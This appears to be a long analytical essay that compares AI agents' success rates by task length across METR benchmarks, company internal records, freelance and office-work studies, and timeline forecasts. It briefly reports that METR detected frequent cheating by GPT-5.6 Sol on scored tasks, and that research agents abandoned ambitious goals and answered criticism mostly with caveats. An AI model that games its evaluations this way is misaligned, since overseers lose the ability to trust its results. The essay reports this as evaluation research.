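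OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly despite these rates. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep agents for three months. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. These are hypothetical choices by people whose employer sells the product. The same researchers complain of "AI slop", and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to fix.

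### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares such internal data with benchmark horizons at an 80 percent success rate. He estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

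To estimate the benchmark horizons, he used a rule of thumb that links METR's horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. The resulting horizons are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times longer than the one at OpenAI, and six hours, which is 41 times longer than the one at Google.

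Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon METR has published is about three hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Newer models may well have longer horizons, but METR hasn't measured them. The measurements are also imprecise. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's first 50% estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

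METR and the companies may also measure human time differently. METR's times come from newcomers to a project, who were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers in its small comparison. At that ratio, three hours of a newcomer's time would be 10 to 37 minutes of a maintainer's. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, its 16 minutes roughly matches METR's measured horizon. Google's 9 minutes is just below the range. The same correction reduces the extrapolated nine hours to between half an hour and an hour and three quarters, which is still two to seven times OpenAI's figure. Naam puts this correction at up to tenfold and argues that the discrepancy is larger.

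METR's tasks are also easier than real work for reasons other than length. Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges, including that agents seldom have to use a limited resource efficiently. Launching a training run commits scarce computing power, and OpenAI's agents do it successfully on their own about a third of the time. Real requests can also be impossible. If one request in ten were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. With a slope of 0.83, which METR's best-predicting fit gives all models, that alone would make the 80% horizon 2.3 times shorter.

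### Is real work improving more slowly?

Naam gives more weight to growth than to the gap, since under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend from June to October. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of this over a slightly longer period.

This estimate uses 2.8 hours, the geometric midpoint, as the typical length of a two-to-four-hour task, and 5.7 hours for the longer group. The conversion formula then gives a horizon for each month. One version uses a separate slope for each month (1.0 for March and 0.66 for October), and the other uses 0.83 for both.

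| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, own slopes | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon, own slopes | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |
| 50% horizon, common slope | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 4.1 times |
| 80% horizon, common slope | 7 min | 28 min | 4.1 times |

With a common slope, both horizons doubled every three and a half months, about as fast as METR's trend. With separate slopes, the 50% horizon doubled every five months and the 80% horizon every 19 months. The same four success rates can therefore support either Naam's conclusion or its opposite. The 80% values are also extrapolated to tasks more than ten times shorter than those used to measure the success rates.

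Naam also had OpenAI's rates for shorter tasks. His unadjusted October figure is below 16 minutes, which supports the flatter curve for that month. If the March curve was just as flat, the 80% horizon grew about as fast as the 50% horizon. If it was steeper, agents got much better at long tasks while their failure rate on short ones fell little, and an employer who needs 80 percent reliability gained little. On METR's tasks the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so a flattening curve in the workplace would be a departure from the benchmark. Four months of records with a changing mix of tasks can't establish that difference. METR's trend is based on about seven years of models, all tested on tasks that users did not choose.

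Published reactions have mostly repeated the comparison or failed to address it. Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's chart as a reason to doubt extrapolated trends but adds no data. The strongest evidence on the other side, METR's investigation of Anthropic, came out shortly before Naam's article. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) and thought AI assistance was the likely main cause. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the investigation as proof that progress has already doubled in speed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.)

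But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that METR measured improvement on clearly defined tasks, without a controlled experiment, and that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending. The finding doesn't refute him, because benchmark scores could rise twice as fast even if agents' success rate on ill-defined work stayed the same.

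### Who decides what counts as success

The way work is judged can change an agent's success rate as much as a year of progress does. METR notes that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole result than when a program scores it. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from the open-source projects in its first developer trial. The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to merge. It lacked adequate tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards. METR estimated that fixing it would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time a developer needed for the whole task.

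An agent can still save an employer labor even when none of its work meets the maintainers' standard. If passing work saves two thirds of a developer's time and 38 percent of attempts pass, the agent saves up to a quarter of the labor, before counting review time.

METR repeated the idea on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug fixes in open-source software, with automatic tests. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models, without being able to rely on the test score. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the original human fixes. After METR adjusted for this strictness, they would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Their acceptance rate for AI changes was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

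How much the horizon shrinks depends on which passes the maintainers reject. If they reject half of the passes at every task length, the success rate cannot exceed 50 percent, and the agent has no 80% horizon. Suppose instead that their rejections lower the odds of success by the same factor at every length, and that a 50 percent pass rate becomes 26 percent. With a slope of 0.83, every horizon then shrinks by a factor of 3.5. A 4-hour 50% horizon becomes 68 minutes, and a 45-minute 80% horizon becomes 13 minutes.

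This probably overstates the loss, because the agents submitted their work once and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would revise and resubmit. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. According to the emptysqua.re blog's review of METR's original paper, the first question to ask about a long task is whether a reliable test for the result exists.

Even when a program grades the task, someone must decide how to score attempts in which the agent cheated. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

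Judges can also change their minds about work they had accepted. In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Office memos rarely get such scrutiny, so success rates may never count their errors.

Research with no fixed answer is harder still. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their model-call budget unspent. Their own automated reviews contained many of the objections that these experts later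 made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

Two rejections are weak evidence of the success rate, since an agent that succeeded three times in four would fail twice in a row about 6 percent of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers. The logs are better evidence than the verdicts because they show the same failures of judgment in both runs.

### Freelance projects

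The lowest success rates come from work that clients had already bought. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers. The projects included architectural drawings, video, product design, games and data analysis, and had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours at a median cost of $200. Agents got the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as equal to the professional's.

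The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or six out of 240. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7 percent. Common failures were poor quality, missing parts and files that wouldn't open. The agents date from autumn 2025, so current rates are probably higher.

GPT-5's METR horizon is a very poor predictor of this result. With a 50% horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes and a slope of 0.83, GPT-5 should succeed on about 27 percent of 11.5-hour tasks. The kind of work explains much of the difference. On OpenAI's GDPval, graders rated GPT-5's work as good as or better than a person's 39 percent of the time, but those tasks were shorter, and many called for documents, spreadsheets or slides. The freelance projects often required an agent to handle sound, video or three-dimensional models and to notice by looking or listening that something was wrong, so an employer in one of these trades can learn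 almost nothing from a software horizon.

### Success rates in everyday use

For the January 2026 report of its *Economic Index*, which tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic had Claude read samples of conversations and judge how long each task would take a person and whether the task had succeeded. Among business customers whose software sends requests to Claude, the success rate fell from about 60 percent on tasks under an hour to about 45 percent on tasks of five hours or more, crossing 50 percent at about three and a half hours. In ordinary chats, the rate fell more slowly with task length, and the fitted line reaches 50 percent at about 19 hours.

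Anthropic suggests that chat users break long tasks into steps and correct Claude as they go, and that they choose tasks they expect Claude to succeed at. METR's agents have neither advantage. The other weakness is that Claude graded its own work, using transcripts that seldom show whether the answer turned out to be right.

The slope of the business figures is more interesting than their 50% horizon. If the typical tasks in the two groups take half an hour and seven hours, the slope is only about 0.23, and the formula would put the 80% horizon at about 30 seconds. That number isn't a realistic estimate, but it confirms that a mixture of real work has no length below which agents are dependable. Customers ask for some short tasks that Claude can't do and some long ones that it does easily, so knowing the kind of task is more useful to them than knowing its length.

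Anthropic also used the success rates to correct its estimate of AI's potential effect on the economy. It had calculated that wide use of its models at the time could raise US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade, if every task succeeded. Weighting the time savings by success reduces the gain by a third, to about 1.2 points, for the work in chats, and by nearly half, to about 1.0, for the work of business customers. The real loss is probably larger, because people also spend time finding and repairing failures. But firms would not keep delegating the tasks that fail, and today's models are better than the ones Anthropic studied.

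### How firms use agents that fail this often

Most firms that use agents limit how long they work without human intervention. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 deployments in detail. In 68 percent of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74 percent of respondents relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Respondents named reliability as the biggest difficulty. The survey can't show how common agents are, because its respondents chose to answer and had already built agents.

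How much work an agent can do in ten steps depends on the field. Judging by the number of actions that Khanal and colleagues' tasks needed, a ten-step limit would let an agent finish an hour of document work but stop it partway through an hour of programming. Stopping after ten steps lets a person catch an error before later steps depend on it, but it also means more interruptions.

OpenAI's researchers use agents more freely. By mid-October, more than two thirds of them ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and over a tenth ran at least 16. A researcher who starts four two-to-four-hour tasks can expect about two to succeed but has to check which ones. If checking costs an eighth as much as the work and errors cost little, the break-even success rate is about 15 percent, so using the agents is worthwhile. If a missed error costs ten times as much as the task, the threshold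 is 55 percent, and an agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time should not get the task. Errors cost little in experiments that a researcher can rerun, but they cost a lot in code that serves millions of users, which is also the kind of code agents do worst at.

Anthropic also keeps people in charge of work that its models mostly do. By its own index, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning it could complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. According to Infobae, no task Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. In one case that The Rundown AI describes, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into service.

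## How many years does a stricter threshold add to a forecast?

On METR's software tasks, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent adds seven months to a year to a forecast at the recent pace of progress. Requiring 99 percent adds two years or a little over three, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At the slower pace that METR measured in early 2025, the delays are about twice as long. For ordinary text work judged by experienced workers, the delays appear to be more than three years at 80 percent and about eleven at 99 percent.

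### The delay formula

An agent's horizon at success rate p is h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β), where h is its 50% horizon and β is the slope. For the horizon at rate p to reach some length L, the 50% horizon therefore has to reach L × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). Getting there from L takes log2(p/(1 − p))/β doublings. If each doubling takes D months and the slope stays the same, the delay in months is

D × log2(p/(1 − p)) / β

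The delay doesn't depend on the task length L, so it is the same for one-hour and one-month tasks. At 80 percent, the odds of success are four to one. The base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so with a slope of 1 the delay is two doubling times.

The table uses two doubling times. Kwa and colleagues found the first, seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025. The second, 3.6 months, is midway between METR's estimates for models since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days).

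| Success rate | D = 7 months, slope 1 | D = 7 months, slope 0.6 | D = 3.6 months, slope 1 | D = 3.6 months, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 months | 23 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 22 months | 37 months | 11 months | 19 months |
| 95% | 30 months | 50 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| 99% | 46 months | 77 months | 24 months | 40 months |
| 99.9% | 70 months | 116 months | 36 months | 60 months |

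At the faster pace, requiring 80 percent success delays the forecast by about 9 months, and requiring 99 percent delays it by about 29 months. These estimates use a slope of 0.83, which best predicted METR's left-out tasks.

The delay depends on D and β only through their ratio. The odds of success on a task of fixed length t are (h/t)^β, so they double every D/β months. The delay is D/β multiplied by the number of doublings needed to go from a 50 percent success rate to the required rate, which is 2 for 80 percent and 6.6 for 99 percent. With D at 3.6 months and β at 0.83, the odds double every 4.3 months.

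OpenAI's internal records give a similar figure without any assumption about the slope. From March to October 2026, the odds that its agents finished a two-to-four-hour task unaided rose 2.9-fold, doubling every 4.6 months. On four-to-eight-hour tasks they rose 3.6-fold, doubling every 3.8 months. If the odds on the shorter tasks kept doubling every 4.6 months, unaided success on them would reach 80 percent in the summer of 2027 and 99 percent in mid-2029. Part of the rise may come from changes in what staff chose to delegate, in which case these dates are too early.

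Measuring progress in odds of success also avoids relying on doubling times, which are misleading in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. In the model Nguyen and Fithian fitted, a gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on a ten-minute task as on a ten-hour one.

### Ord's delays

Ord published the first estimates of this kind in 2025. Assuming a seven-month doubling time and a constant hazard rate, he calculated that the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon does. The lag is about two years for the 90% horizon, four for the 99% horizon and six for the 99.9% horizon. Each additional nine divides the horizon by about ten, and recovering that factor takes 3.3 doublings, or about two years.

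Ord's figures are rounded. The constant-hazard formula gives 11, 19, 43 and 66 months. With a 3.6-month doubling time, these become 6, 10, 22 and 34 months, and each further nine of reliability adds one year instead of two. A forecaster who adds Ord's 2025 delays to a 2026 trend therefore makes the delays nearly twice as long as they should be.

Ord has since replaced the constant hazard with a Weibull curve, which lengthens the delays again. With a shape parameter of 0.6, each delay is divided by 0.6, so the four delays at the faster pace become 10, 16, 37 and 57 months. These are close to the last column of the table, so both Ord's revised view and METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 put the 99.9% horizon about five years behind the 50% horizon.

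### If reliability improves faster than length

A fixed slope means that agents become more reliable on easy work only as fast as they learn to do hard work. Developers might improve reliability faster, for example by training agents to check their results before submitting them, which would raise the slope.

An agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. If the 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a successor two years later would have a 50% horizon of roughly 1,200 hours. On that same 50% trend, the successor's 99% horizon would be 35 minutes if the slope were still 0.6, but 12 hours, about 20 times longer, if the slope had risen to 1.

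A falling slope has as large an effect in the other direction. If the slope fell from 0.83 to 0.74 while the 50% horizon doubled, the 99% horizon wouldn't grow at all. The 80% horizon is much less sensitive to the slope, which would have to fall to 0.59 to stop its growth.

A common slope fit METR's data better than separate slopes did, and a large study of office work, described below, found no significant change in slope between older and newer models. In OpenAI's records, the odds of success rose faster on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which hints at a falling slope. But the two groups of tasks are close in length, and their mix changed over the period. A fixed slope is the sensible default for success rates up to about 80 or 90 percent. At 99 percent it is little more than a convenience, because nobody has measured success at that level.

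### If the trend bends

The other assumption is that each doubling takes the same time. Forecasts for stricter thresholds depend on it more because they involve more doublings. At a slope of 0.83, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by eight doublings, and the 80% horizon trails it by 2.4. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the delay at 99% would shrink from 29 months to about 20. If each took 10% more, the delay would grow to 41 months. The delay at 80% would stay between 8 and 9.5 months either way.

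The data don't show whether the trend is speeding up, slowing down or holding steady. Moss, whose item-response model appeared earlier, fitted four growth curves for ability over time to METR's newer suite. One rises steadily, giving a constant doubling time, a quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fit the past with nearly identical accuracy and calibration. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and the data left his initial guess about that date unchanged.

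Their forecasts differ by years. The table gives his average dates for agents to reach one-month tasks and 125-year tasks. He associates the 125-year figure with full automation of programming. The table leaves out the saturating curve, which almost never gets that far. "Average" refers to the horizon at an 80 percent success rate over easy and hard tasks together, which is the marginal horizon that an employer cares about.

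| Growth curve | One month, 50% | One month, 80% average | 125 years, 50% | 125 years, 80% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Sept 2028 | Oct 2030 | July 2032 | Aug 2034 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Jan 2029 | Dec 2029 | Dec 2030 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | June 2029 | June 2030 | Sept 2031 |

For month-long tasks, the required success rate affects the forecast date more than the choice of curve does. Raising the rate from 50 to 80 percent adds 14 to 25 months, while changing the curve moves the 50 percent date by 10 months. For 125-year tasks, the choice of curve matters more, moving the date by two and a half years at 50 percent and by more than three and a half years at 80 percent.

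Moss writes in his summary that using the marginal horizon instead of the horizon for a typical task changes timelines by no more than about a year. But in his table, the date for month-long tasks on the steady curve moves by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent also delays his dates by more than METR's figures imply, because his marginal 80% horizons are so short. With his 4.3-month doubling time and METR's common slope, that delay would be 10 months instead of 25.

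Moss's dates for month-long tasks may also look late because he counted all 730 hours of a calendar month instead of the 167 hours of a working month. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. At 4.3 months per doubling, a later model would reach 167 hours in the autumn of 2027. Moss's date of September 2028 fits 730 hours better. The choice between the two definitions can move a forecast by nine months, about as much as the choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate.

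Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people matter less to the forecast. The 2.3-fold shift that ErnestScribbler considered possible would move it by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, its estimate of the doubling time could also be wrong.

### Forecasts that fix a success rate

METR's long-range forecasts use a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a 50% horizon of one hour in February 2025, doubling every seven months. On that trend, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in mid-2029. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would reach it in the summer of 2030 and the 99% horizon in the spring of 2033.

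In introducing a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR says that agents may match human researchers on challenging months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends hold. That claim mostly holds at a stricter threshold. Even at 99% success and a slope of 0.6, the 2025 trend reaches a task horizon of one working month in late 2035. If the forecast instead starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and uses a 3.6-month doubling time, the 50% date is spring 2027 and the 99% date is between spring 2029 and summer 2030.

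The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, uses an 80% horizon on METR-style tasks to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

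Cutting the required horizon to a third saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Changing the required success rate has effects of similar size. With a slope of 0.83 and a four-month doubling time, requiring 50 percent instead of 80 would make the forecast date about 10 months earlier, while requiring 90 percent would make it nearly 6 months later and 99 percent 22 months later. A one-year horizon at 80 percent is the same requirement as a five-year horizon at 50 percent or one working week at 99 percent. The claim that automating programming takes "a one-year horizon" therefore means little without a success rate.

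An earlier forecast from the same group shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Its AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, imagined AI taking over AI research during 2027. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter pointed out that the scenario's fastest curve showed four hours by the end of 2025 and called the result strong evidence against the scenario. The forecast did miss at 80%, since GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of 55 minutes, and Claude Mythos Preview was still at about three hours in April 2026. But Opus 4.5 had passed four hours at 50% in November 2025, so the same curve would have been on time with the lower threshold.

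The group has since relied less on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August that they didn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two methods, one that extrapolates revenue and another, which they prefer, that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Using speedup is a good way to avoid the threshold problem, because total speed already reflects the time people lose to failures and checking. But speedup is harder to measure than a pass rate, as METR's trials with developers showed.

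In November the same forecasters moved their dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the gain. They concluded that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50 percent.

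This milestone differs from the automated coder and has no specified success rate. A company reaches it when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers without AI. No people would remain to catch the agents' mistakes, so by the break-even formula this milestone requires a higher success rate on costly work than one that keeps human reviewers. If all progress ran 1.7 times faster than the 3.6-month trend, the 24-month delay at 99 percent would shrink to 14 months, but recent doubling times probably already include some of that speedup.

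### Text-based work judged by workers

All these forecasts rest on software tasks. The widest evidence on other work comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group at MIT. The group had GPT-4 search the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupational tasks for those on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them, with each answer limited to 700 words.

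Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that a model had written them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without changes, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The data cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. The median task takes a person 2 hours 45 minutes.

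Across all models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. In roughly half of the 22 job families, including legal work and healthcare, the researchers found no reliable effect of length.

The slope is about 0.12 in the units used here. Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve to all of METR's models together and got a slope four times as steep. At 0.12, the conversion formula gives an 80% horizon less than 1/100,000 as long as the 50% horizon, so a single horizon is nearly useless for describing this work. The best models of 2025 had an 80% horizon of about five minutes.

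Progress looks very fast or rather slow, depending on the measure. The length of task that leading models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's suite. But when success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small rise in those rates greatly increases the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate itself. On tasks of about an hour and a half, it rose from 60 percent in spring 2024 to just over 70 percent in summer 2025.

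The odds of success rose from 1.5 successes per failure to about 2.4 in fifteen months. That is growth of roughly half each year, so the odds double in about 20 months, compared with about four months on METR's tasks. With a 20-month doubling time, the delay formula gives nearly three and a half years between 50 and 80 percent success and about eleven years between 50 and 99 percent.

Their own projections are consistent with this. If the trend holds, leading models will produce acceptable answers on 88 to 97 percent of tasks by 2030, with the longest tasks at the bottom of the range. They would reach an average worker's quality on 85 to 96 percent of tasks and superior quality on 78 to 91 percent. At the same rate of improvement, requiring average quality adds about eight months to the forecast, and requiring superior quality adds two to three years. Near-perfect success at average quality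 would come around 2035.

Mertens and colleagues call these dates an upper bound on the speed of progress, since spending on computing power can't keep growing as it has. They also considered whether the flat curve is an artifact of the data. Errors in the reported task lengths would flatten it, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the gap with METR. Dropping the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed the slope of its curve.

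A more serious weakness is that the long tasks may be smaller than their stated lengths suggest, since few jobs that take a person 20 hours end in 700 words. That would make the curve too flat. Raters can also be inconsistent. If one rating in ten were a coin flip, a perfect model would score 95 percent, and the measured rate would not reach 99 percent however much models improved. The projection to 2035 assumes that raters are consistent enough to measure near-perfect success rates. The examples also came with all the necessary information, which real requests often lack, so real success rates are probably lower.

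### Eighty percent on eight-hour tasks

To make the different kinds of evidence comparable, the table extends each trend to the date when agents would succeed on 80 percent of tasks that take a person eight hours.

| Evidence | Date |
|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, from Claude Mythos Preview's 3 h 6 min, doubling every 3.6 months | autumn 2026 |
| Text tasks judged by workers, with the odds growing by half each year | mid-2027 |
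| OpenAI's unaided research tasks of four to eight hours | autumn 2027 |
| Moss's marginal horizon of six minutes in early 2026, doubling every 4.3 months | spring 2028 |

The first date has passed, and METR has not published a measurement that confirms it. All four dates are based on the same success rate and nearly the same task length, so the year and a half between the earliest and latest comes from the choice of tasks and judges. That gap is longer than the delay between reaching 50 and 80 percent success on METR's suite.

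A forecaster who expects agents to reach this bar only in 2030 must assume that progress will slow, or have in mind a kind of work on which agents do much worse than on any of the four. A persistent gap between benchmarks and the workplace could explain part of the extra time. Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI, for example, is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress.

### One analyst's report

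Suppose a financial analyst takes four hours, at a cost of $200, to write a report explaining why a department overspent. An agent run costs $5 and a review $25, as in the earlier example, so the break-even rates are the same.

Two trends link those rates to dates. On the MIT curve, leading models had a success rate of about 55 percent on four-hour text tasks in spring 2024. Agents reached a 50 percent success rate on METR's four-hour software tasks in autumn 2025, and their odds of success have doubled every 4.3 months since.

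| Loss from a missed error | Errors caught | Break-even rate | Date, text-task trend | Date, software trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 90% | 55% | spring 2024 | late 2025 |
| $2,000 | 60% | 82% | mid-2027 | mid-2026 |
| $20,000 | 90% | 92% | end of 2029 | early 2027 |
| $20,000 | 60% | 98% | mid-2033 | autumn 2027 |

The text-task trend is the better guide for this report because a program can't check an explanation of overspending. But the MIT raters saw answers to short, complete requests, and an analyst's agent would first have to find the figures in the company's accounts. The dates in the first row are therefore too early for most companies.

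The forecast date depends most on the loss from a missed error. On the text-task trend, raising that loss from $2,000 to $20,000 adds five and a half years when reviewers catch 90 percent of errors. Lowering the catch rate from 90 to 60 percent adds a little over three years with either loss. With the larger loss, making the agent free brings the date forward by only about a month, and doubling the cost of review delays it by five months.

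The trend is the next largest input, and its effect grows with the required success rate. Switching from the text-task trend to the software trend moves the 92 percent date by about three years and the 98 percent date by nearly six. An employer can estimate the loss from past mistakes, but it must repeatedly test new models on the same old reports to learn which trend fits its own work.
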